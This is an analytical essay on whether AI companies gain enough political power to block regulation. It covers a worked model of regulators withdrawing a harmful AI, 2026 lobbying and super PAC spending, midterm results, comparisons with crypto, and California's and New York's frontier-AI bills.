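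It is hard to tell whether mergers cause more lobbying, because a company that expects a fight over regulation might merge and hire lobbyists for the same reason. Cowgill and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. First, they compared the same companies over time while allowing for existing trends, which works if the remaining differences in merger timing are unrelated to the rewards of lobbying. Second, they tested whether, when a wave of mergers swept the economy, lobbying rose more among companies whose earlier characteristics made them more exposed to it. Both methods gave similar results. They found little sign that companies had raised their lobbying spending beforehand to get the merger approved, or that merged companies lobbied more because they faced greater political risk.

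This is fairly good evidence that mergers cause more lobbying, but weaker evidence that market power is the reason. A merged company is also bigger, and the effects were stronger among larger companies. But the effects were also stronger for mergers within a single industry, which fits the market-power explanation because those mergers remove a competitor. Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge that McCarty and Shahshahani, whose 2023 study compared whole industries, found no strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying.

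The figures measure lobbying effort and can't show whether it changed any law. Spending may also be a poor guide to power. If Gratton and Lee are right, a company with loyal customers and a product that is costly to regulate can get its way without buying favours, though it would still want to tell politicians how much a regulation would hurt. The study also applies only indirectly to frontier labs, because they have grown mainly by attracting customers and investors and much less by merging with one another.

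### Can politics lock in a technology?

In Callander's account of political lock-in, early companies lobby for standards that suit their own approach. The lock-in depends on newcomers copying that approach so that nobody can use such standards against them. He sees it as pure waste because it has no offsetting benefit, whereas an industry locked in by experience gets better at making the technology it sticks with.

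The formal models support part of this. Foarta and colleagues show why a politician might impose a standard that excludes the weaker firm. But both firms in their model use the same kind of technology, so it can't show whether a newcomer would abandon a different approach.

Gratton and Lee argue that several companies might want a common standard because it can protect them from regulation. Suppose that no company has enough customers to block a regulation alone, but together they do. One company could then build a product that complies easily. Voters would pass the regulation, and that company would take the whole market. An industry standard that rules out the compliant design prevents this. Gratton and Lee call the arrangement a "political cartel". If it happened in AI, the industry would be locked into an approach partly because that approach was hard to regulate.

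Callander offers no evidence that political lock-in is happening in AI. The similarity of today's leading models doesn't prove it, because labs had settled on much the same methods before governments wrote rules for them. They had good commercial reasons to, since the methods worked and researchers carried them between labs.

Better evidence would start with a specific rule that a rival approach could not satisfy, such as a compulsory safety test that makes sense only for language models. Researchers would need lobbying records showing that leading labs pushed for the feature that excludes the rival, and engineers would need to find no good safety reason for that feature. Researchers could then check whether developers and investors dropped other approaches after the rule appeared, and whether those approaches did better in countries without it. If they declined just as fast in those countries,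 market forces would be the more likely cause.

Some rules could work against lock-in. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. Those duties mainly affect developers who build AI the way the largest labs do, and a newcomer whose method needed far less computing power would normally avoid them.

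## When does waiting cost policymakers the power to act?

Callander doesn't say how fast policymakers lose the ability to withdraw AI as the industry grows. Adding that loss to Gans's example shows when it matters. The combined example appears in neither paper, and its numbers are invented.

### Adding politics to Gans's example

As before, full use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, the damage is 4 if the AI is harmful, the chance of harm is 20% and the discount factor is 0.9. The regulator allows a share x of all possible uses in the first period, and x is also its chance of discovering any harm.

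Now suppose that when the regulator tries to withdraw a harmful AI, the industry blocks the withdrawal with probability sx. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how readily market growth turns into political power through jobs, money or loyal users. If s is 0.5 and the AI has reached 60% of its possible uses (x = 0.6), the industry has a 30% chance of blocking the withdrawal. If it succeeds, existing uses continue but the AI can't spread further.

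If the industry could never block a withdrawal, allowing x would be worth 0.18 + 0.74x, as in Gans's reversible case. Of that, 0.54x comes from being able to withdraw a harmful AI. But with probability sx the industry blocks the withdrawal, and a share x then stays in use, which costs 0.54x × sx × x = 0.54sx³. The value is therefore

V = 0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54sx³

The last term contains a cube because wider use increases the chance that the regulator discovers the harm, the chance that the industry blocks the withdrawal, and the amount of harmful AI left in use after a block. V is highest at x = √(0.74/(1.62s)), or at full use (x = 1) if that value exceeds 1.

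| s | Best first-period use | Value of the best use | Value of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Allowing no use in the first period is worth 0.18 whatever s is. Full use stops being best once s exceeds about 0.46.

If the chance of getting stuck is fixed, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the limit in this example is about 69%. The limit is lower if the industry's power grows as AI is used more, because restraint then keeps the industry weaker as well as leaving less of the AI to withdraw.

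### How the regulator loses

If the AI turns out to be harmful, the regulator can fail by not finding out before the second period, or by finding out and being too weak to act. When s is 1, the chances are:

| First-period use | Doesn't find out | Finds out, but the industry blocks withdrawal | Finds out and withdraws the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
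| 68% | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Full | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The regulator can lose the race by being too cautious as well as too permissive. Even the best policy, which allows the AI in 68% of uses, fails to remove a harmful AI 78% of the time. The regulator accepts this because the AI is probably safe and people benefit from using it. Discovering the harm is useful even when the regulator can't remove the AI, because it keeps the AI out of the remaining 32% of uses.

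The odds are this bad because policymakers need wide use to learn, wide use gives the industry power, and the industry will use that power to defend a product that policymakers know is harmful. Weakening any of these conditions improves the odds. If s fell to 0.5, for example, policymakers following the best policy would withdraw a harmful AI 50% of the time instead of 22%.

### Two meanings of waiting

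Callander uses "wait" in two senses. He warns that a policymaker who waits to learn, letting AI spread unregulated in the meantime, may find the industry too strong to stop. But he also says that if laboratories could reveal the harms, regulators should wait before allowing the industry to flourish, which means holding AI back.

Holding AI back keeps the industry weak, so the regulator reaches the second period with full authority. But if the regulator can learn only from AI's use, it won't know whether to exercise that authority, so allowing no use is worth only 0.18. The regulator learns the most when it lets AI spread, but this also strengthens the industry the most. Letting AI spread is worth 0.92 if the industry can't turn growth into power and 0.38 if it can do so fully.

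Holding back becomes more attractive if people use the time to test for the harm or prepare for it. If laboratory tests had a 62% chance of finding the harm, allowing no use in the first period would be worth 0.51, as much as the best policy when s is 1. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a version of their model in which harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is in wide use. If a period without AI let society cut the damage from 4 to 2, holding back would be worth 0.54.

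The argument for letting an industry grow first depends on what the government can do later. Beraja and Buera (2026), in *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, find that a wait-and-see approach may be better than early regulation in some highly innovative industries, including digital ones. They worry that a few firms will dominate the market, and the government in their model commits to doing whatever it takes to restore competition if that happens. In the combined example, such a government has an s of 0. Callander doubts that a government could keep such a promise once the industry had grown.

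Winter and Bullock also want to avoid heavy rules for now, but they want governments to use the time to hire experts, set up secure testing and pass flexible legal powers. They warn that this takes years, and that governments that start only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Such preparation would let a regulator learn more from the same amount of use. It would do less about s, because a well-staffed agency can still lose a vote in the legislature.

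### Slowing the industry or weakening its influence

Suppose s is 1 and the AI is in full use. The value is then 0.38. A regulator who could go back and choose the ideal speed would raise the value to 0.51. Cutting s by a quarter without changing the speed would raise it slightly more. Cutting s to zero would raise it to 0.92, a gain about four times as large as the gain from choosing the ideal speed.

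This supports Callander's preference for separating market success from political power over restraining the industry's growth. But the calculation assumes that the government can cut s without difficulty, when a real government would have to get the reform past the industry it was meant to weaken. A government that has banned the AI would gain nothing from a lower s, because it has no industry resisting it, but it would gain 0.33 by moving from no use to 68%.

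Other numbers can be put into the general formula:

V = δ(b − μd) + x[(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)] − δμ(d − b)sx³

As before, b is the benefit, d the damage, μ the probability of harm and δ the weight on the second period. The last column below shows how large a cut in s would be worth as much as choosing the ideal speed, when both changes start from full use and an s of 1.

| Change to the example | Full use is best until s passes | Best use when s is 1 | Equivalent cut in s |
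|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 68% | 25% |
| 10% chance of harm | No limit | 100% | 0% |
| 30% chance of harm | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 2% chance of harm, damage of 40 | 0.43 | 65% | 28% |
| Second period counts five times as much as the first | 0.36 | 60% | 36% |

The probability of harm matters most. At 10%, the regulator should allow full use no matter how powerful the industry may become, though a lower s would still help. At 30%, full use is worth −0.38 when s is 1, and even the best policy is worth only 0.02, so the regulator loses little by keeping the AI off the market. Making the harm rarer but larger changes little if the expected damage stays the same.

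Exactly how the industry's power grows matters less. If the chance of a block rose with the square root or the square of use, the best policy at an s of 1 would still be to allow between 67% and 70% use. A sudden jump in power would matter more. In Gratton and Lee's theory of political hold-up, a company escapes regulation once regulating it would hurt enough voters. If the industry could block nothing up to 50% use and everything beyond that, the regulator should stop at 50%, which would be worth 0.55.

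The formula implies that a regulator who would adopt the AI even without learning anything should never allow less than 58% in the first period, however strong the industry. This minimum is suspect because it comes from Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. If small trials are informative, the minimum disappears.

### Opponents and visible harm

A growing industry also gains opponents, as Uber did among New York's drivers. Suppose s is 1, but opponents gain strength as use spreads and cancel half of the industry's power at full use. If the chance of a block is x − 0.5x², full use is best again and worth 0.65. The result is the same if the industry's power stops rising once the chance of a block reaches 50%. The limited feedback loop that Foarta and colleagues describe is one reason to expect such a ceiling. Both objections change the assumption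 that power keeps growing with the market.

Visible harm changes s. In the example, the industry has to block a withdrawal after the regulator has found the harm, when the public may know about it too. An industry that easily defeats a precautionary bill might do much worse against angry voters, so an estimate of s based on its ordinary lobbying record could be too high.

There is experimental evidence that scandals do make voters angry enough to want regulation. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and had some of them read news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data. In all four countries, those who read the coverage became more supportive of regulating technology companies and considered the issue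 more important. The change in importance may matter more, because politicians can safely ignore a majority that doesn't care much. People who came to see the issue as more important were also more willing to take political action over it. But the experiment measured what people said in a survey, not whether legislators responded.

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) examined votes in the US House of Representatives after five environmental disasters, including the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On average, representatives were less likely to support bills tied to those disasters than other environmental bills of the same period. Newspaper coverage returned to its usual level within a couple of years.

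Public alarm after an accident may not be enough to get an industry restricted. Within a month of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the share of Americans who opposed building more nuclear plants rose from 30% to 45%. That November, the House voted 217 to 161 to make the nuclear regulator report which reactors met its safety rules. But on the same day it voted 254 to 135 against a six-month halt to new construction permits, although the halt would have affected eight plants at most.

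Disasters may still be useful to regulators, despite Kahn's average. Environmentalists may propose bolder bills after a disaster, and a bolder bill can lose some votes and still change more than a timid one. After toxic waste was discovered at Love Canal in New York state, for example, Congress created a $1.6 billion clean-up fund, paid for mostly by taxes on the oil and chemical industries. Representatives also differed in how they reacted to disasters, and liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to vote for more protection.

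Election timing helps explain when public anger has an effect. After storms and other natural disasters, state regulators were more likely to side with consumers if voters favoured regulation and the chief regulator faced an election soon, according to *How the Unorganized Mass Public (Sometimes) Gets Represented in Regulatory Politics*. Galanis et al. (2026) use the term "attention–policy translation failure" for the gap between disasters' effect on public beliefs and their effect on climate policy.

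Visible harm therefore probably lowers s most when it is sudden, has an obvious culprit and comes shortly before an election. An AI agent shutting down a hospital might meet all three conditions. A slow decline in pupils' writing would meet none of them, since parents would notice it only gradually.

### Faster learning

Policymakers might also learn about a harm before the industry has had time to organise. The trials that Guerreiro and colleagues propose would let them do this where a small group of users can reveal the harm, because policymakers would not have to wait for the wide use that also gives the industry power.

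The earlier trial covers 5% of uses and has a 60% chance of revealing the harm. Even when s is 1, it is worth 0.51, as much as letting the AI spread to 68%. With an 80% chance of revealing the harm, it would be worth 0.62. The industry has only a 5% chance of blocking a withdrawal at that stage, and a block would leave only 5% of the harmful uses in place.

Real companies may gain political power while their sales are still small, because investors pay for expected future sales, and a high valuation can fund campaigns, as it did for the crypto industry. If the industry could only protect existing uses, the trial would still be worth 0.50, even if the industry were certain to block every withdrawal. But if it could also force the AI's release to everyone after the trial had revealed the harm, the trial would be worth only 0.19, barely more than learning nothing. A regulator who runs trials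 therefore needs, above all, the power to refuse a wider release.

### A divided industry

Callander hopes that AI companies will compete with one another in politics as well as in the market. That would lower s, but if Callander and Li are right about competition, it could also leave policymakers with less information.

Suppose a split halves both s and the chance of discovering harm at any level of use. If s starts at 1, the value of the best policy rises only from 0.513 to 0.515, so the regulator gains almost nothing. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Callander and Li study what companies tell a regulator, and much of the evidence about AI comes from watching people use it. But rivals have little reason to fight each other over a rule that costs them all the same, such as a compulsory delay before release, and a divided industry may unite against it.

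### How long a block lasts

The example has only two periods, so a regulator who loses in the second never gets the further chances that real governments get. If a later election ended the block halfway through the second period, society would suffer half the loss, which is equivalent to halving s.

Whether policymakers can act later depends on what is blocking them now. *The Closing Window* classifies the influence of AI companies as reversible, but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. It adds that influential companies can make this dependence worse. A few years of successful lobbying could therefore leave a later government with AI that schools and hospitals can no longer do without, even if the companies have since lost their influence in the legislature.

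## How much political power has the AI industry gained?

Money was the only one of Callander's four sources of political power that the American AI industry clearly had by late 2026. Few voters worked in the industry, its message was unpopular, and people in many constituencies were fighting its data centres.

The money comes more from high valuations than from current sales. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, while the whole American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion in 2025.

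### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic barely lobbied the federal government in 2023. Their reported spending has grown every year since.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | Just under $3 million | $3.1 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.2 million | Nearly $2 million |

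PowerMap (2026), a website, compiled the totals for 2023 and 2024 from lobbying disclosures. OpenAI's quarterly lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in the last quarter of 2023 to $510,000 a year later, and had reached $920,000 by the third quarter of 2025, according to Ithildin, another website. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2025 and spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

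Older technology companies still spend much more on lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026 Meta spent $7.1 million, Alphabet $4.1 million and Microsoft $2.6 million, according to figures that Tech Oversight, a campaign group, took from Issue One, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. But Meta's spending has levelled off. *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) reports that it spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for the same quarter of 2026.

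Lobbying spending by the AI specialists is growing much faster. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) in October 2026, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals are higher than the companies' own figures in the table, so the two series can't be combined, but both show rapid growth.

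These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the $2 million it spent on lobbying between April and June would buy less than half an hour of computing. Nvidia's lobbying budget rose from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, while export rules were costing it an estimated $50 billion in sales to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. With that much money at stake, lobbyists are worth paying for even if they have only a slight chance of changing the rules.

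Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Some represented industries that feel threatened by AI rather than the companies that make it. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, Bloomberg Government reported. On copyright at least, AI companies face organised opponents with experienced lobbyists.

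### Who funds the AI super PACs?

Super PACs are American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates and parties. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on such spending, counted over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given before the 2026 midterms. Its total includes gifts to nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

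The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its supporters argue that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

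Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) put the company's gifts at $40 million and reported that Public First Action passed $3 million to a group supporting a congressional candidate. The $3 million could have come from other donors, so the payment doesn't prove that anyone broke the condition, but a gift that pays for a nonprofit's other work frees other money for elections.

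Critics suspect Anthropic supports regulation for commercial reasons. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle. An established lab would gain from rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. But it might also support those rules because it thinks AI is dangerous, and it could make the same donations for either reason.

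The two networks disagree about safety rules, but their donors agree about much else. Axios reported that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement, AI in health care and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for using AI in science. Other AI companies' disagreement with Anthropic over safety testing gives them no reason to oppose it on any of these issues.

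### One expensive primary

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of it went to one race, the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores was running. Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, though counts that include fewer groups are lower. Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

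So the side that spent less won, but it didn't gain much, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have cared more about the effect on other politicians, who now know that a bill like the RAISE Act can bring $8 million of hostile advertising, but also even more money in support and national attention. Bores argued that the race had moved AI from a minor issue to the forefront of politics.

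Both groups appeared to succeed in most of the other primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their nominations and only one had lost. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. Some of these candidates would have won anyway, but money probably matters more in a primary than in a general election, because voters can't choose by party and may know little about the candidates.

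In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Chris Gober, who won a crowded primary, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a sitting Democrat, who finished the night just over 1,000 votes ahead, as Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported. If AI money changed any results in 2026, it was probably in primaries like these. But in the Illinois primaries, the AI and cryptocurrency industries "spent big and lost often", Fortune (2026) reported.

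### The November results

AI groups did badly in the closest contests of the general election. The table covers competitive races in which they had spent money, either in November or in the primaries. The sums are from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
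| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, from Public First | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, from Leading the Future | Lost |
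| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson, from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, from Public First | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Evans lost |

The industry spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive general election contest. Stan gives a higher figure for this spending, $4.8 million, and attributes it to two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. The winner, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

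All seven losing candidates whom AI groups had supported were Republicans, in an election that gave Democrats control of Congress. AI money wasn't enough to save them in a bad year for their party, but most of them might have lost whatever the AI groups did, so the results don't show that taking the money hurt them.

In Colorado, the winners included the part of the industry that wants more regulation. You Can Push Back, a group that campaigns on AI regulation with money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, also spent $977,000 supporting Manny Rutinel, who unseated Evans, in his primary. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout.

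### Why win rates don't measure influence

A political group can win nearly every race by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, about as many as expected by chance.

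A low win rate can also be misleading, because an industry that supported only underdogs would lose often even if its money made every race closer. To measure the money's effect on elections, researchers would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it.

Even then they would miss influence that doesn't depend on who wins. A donation to a candidate who is sure to win can't change the result, but it may make the winner more willing to take the donor's calls. Citation Needed, White's website, lists 20 candidates who received direct contributions from AI companies and executives in races where AI super PACs stayed out. Eleven won, all in seats that forecasters rated solid or likely for their party, and seven lost. The recipients included the House leaders of both parties, Republican Mike Johnson ($108,887) and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries ($104,300). Both candidates in North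 Carolina's Senate race also received money.

The influence of threats is even harder to measure. If a legislator drops a bill because a super PAC might attack, the super PAC has influenced policy without spending anything, and no election result will show it. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from this fear, and that its losses in 2026 have weakened it. Leading the Future may have the same problem, since politicians have now seen its candidates lose.

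### Data centres and public opinion

The industry's groups mostly avoided talking to voters about AI. According to *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, an NBC News article about the first primaries, their advertisements were "about everything except AI". Crypto groups have also mostly avoided talking to voters about crypto. A group with a popular cause would normally mention it, so leaving AI out is a fair sign that the industry's consultants thought its message would not win votes.

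Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, have done the most to turn voters against the industry. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. On election day in 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win.

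People can oppose a data centre near their homes without thinking data centres are bad for the country, just as they often object to nearby airports and prisons even if they think the country needs them. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey, only about a third of Americans said that data centres did more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life (Fortune, 2026).

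Anger about data centres helps policymakers regulate frontier labs only if politicians or campaigners connect the two issues. A voter who worries about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether a government agency should test AI models before release. Companies could satisfy that voter by paying for their own power stations or building somewhere else, without any change to the rules on AI models.

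Data centres bring AI companies into many more constituencies, but they have not become the political asset they could have been. A finished data centre needs few permanent staff, so many more people in a constituency live near it than work there.

The AI industry has far more users than workers. More than a billion people use AI, which could give the companies the kind of platform power that Uber had. But many users live outside the United States, and many Americans who use a chatbot also dislike data centres or fear for their jobs. Like Uber's passengers, users would probably act only if their own service were threatened. Opposition to a data centre hardly affects a chatbot's users, so they have little reason to defend the data centre.

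### A change of tactics

The industry's groups became more cautious after the primaries. Just before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

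Sledge's interviewees thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the companies had underestimated how much people despised the new data centres. That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if the groups had spent their money where it would have the most effect. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and contested general elections are expensive because both parties spend heavily on them. Altman's remark is better evidence that the industry was disappointed, because he had little reason to publicise his own side's failure.

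After Bores lost, Fortune judged that AI companies were getting very little for their spending across 35 elections. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought it was too early to call any strategy a success or a failure.

### What happened with crypto

Callander cites crypto as an example of how quickly a new industry can gain political power, and the AI groups copied its methods. The crypto group Fairshake built up a very large fund for the 2024 elections and used it to punish candidates who wanted strict regulation and reward allies in both parties. Its most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee, and it took credit when he lost his seat. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

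In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on crypto. It set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Much of the crypto industry wanted the law because clear rules would make it easier for banks and ordinary customers to use stablecoins. The House passed a broader bill on crypto trading the same month.

The order of events suggests that the money worked, but crypto had other advantages. Donald Trump had courted the industry during his campaign and supported the law as president. Many of Fairshake's allies also didn't need its help. White reports that 82% of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, a group linked to Coinbase, had at least a 75% chance of winning. Brown might have lost even without the crypto money, because Trump carried his state easily.

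When Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026, crypto groups spent $64 million to defeat him, the most they have ever spent on one race, but he won. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent in that election cycle supported losing candidates.

AI companies are in a weaker political position than crypto companies were in 2024. In Olson's terms, crypto was then close to an obscure tariff. Few voters had strong opinions about how to regulate stablecoins, so legislators could please the industry at little risk. AI has become a national issue that affects people's jobs, their children's schools and the land near their homes, and opponents can campaign on all three. AI companies are also more divided. Crypto companies largely agreed on what they wanted from Congress, but AI companies paid for advertising on both sides of the argument over Bores.

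One advantage AI has over crypto is that far more people and companies use it. If offices and hospitals come to depend on AI, their managers will have a reason to oppose some restrictions even if no super PAC asks them to, whereas crypto has never had many customers like that.

### Is the industry strong?

The AI industry is better described as rich but unpopular, at least in elections. Anthropic's spending on computing power grew from $433 million a year in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year in late 2026, but the industry's ability to win votes has not visibly grown to a comparable degree. The 2026 election results suggest that s, the worked example's measure of how readily growth becomes power, is well below 1 for elections.

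Election results may understate the industry's power, however. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reported that six of the companies it studied had a total of 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Lobbyists work on contracts, budgets and the details of bills, which few voters follow, so AI's unpopularity matters less there. Donors are also unlikely to stop spending because of poor election results. The $180 million that the Campaign Legal Center counted is less than 0.02% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, so donors could lose most of their races and still think the spending worthwhile if it prevented one costly law.

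The executive branch has been willing to act against individual labs. Axios reported that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, and that the company's models went offline while it hurried to negotiate. The government also delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission sent both companies subpoenas in October for documents about recent security incidents. The White House, however, was still relying mainly on the industry to police itself voluntarily.

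Anthropic's case is the closest so far to the withdrawal in the worked example, and the industry didn't block it. But it was an easy test for the government, because customers could use OpenAI's or Google's models while Anthropic's were offline. A rule that took the same product away from every lab's customers at once would affect many more voters and give the two camps a reason to oppose it together.

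## Have AI rules weakened as the industry has grown?

If Callander is right, AI should become harder to regulate every year, even as governments learn more about it. Later bills should require less of companies, take longer to pass or fail altogether. Events since 2023 only partly match this prediction. Legislators in California and New York proposed strict laws and ended up with milder ones, and the European Union has postponed part of its AI Act. But frontier labs now face binding laws that didn't exist in 2023, and several proposals from 2026 are tougher than the laws of 2025, even though the industry is far richer.

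### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill called SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for changes. Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and the legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

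Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, but the largest labs must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
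| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but the final version left them out. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European safety arrangements.

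The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is the best example for the race argument, because the rules became much weaker under the same sponsor and governor. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed, also excludes smaller models. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

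He may have signed SB 53 because he wanted to learn more before restricting anything, rather than because of pressure from the industry. After the veto he asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But they also saw value in outside checks on the labs, which SB 53 doesn't require.

### New York and Illinois

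New York's legislature passed Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. Its original version, like SB 1047, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first violation could cost $10 million and later ones $30 million. Technology companies and investors campaigned against it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the release ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with wording from SB 53. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the labs. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

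The industry didn't get everything it wanted. Hochul signed the act days after President Trump ordered his administration to fight state AI laws, and New York's reporting deadline is still much shorter than California's.

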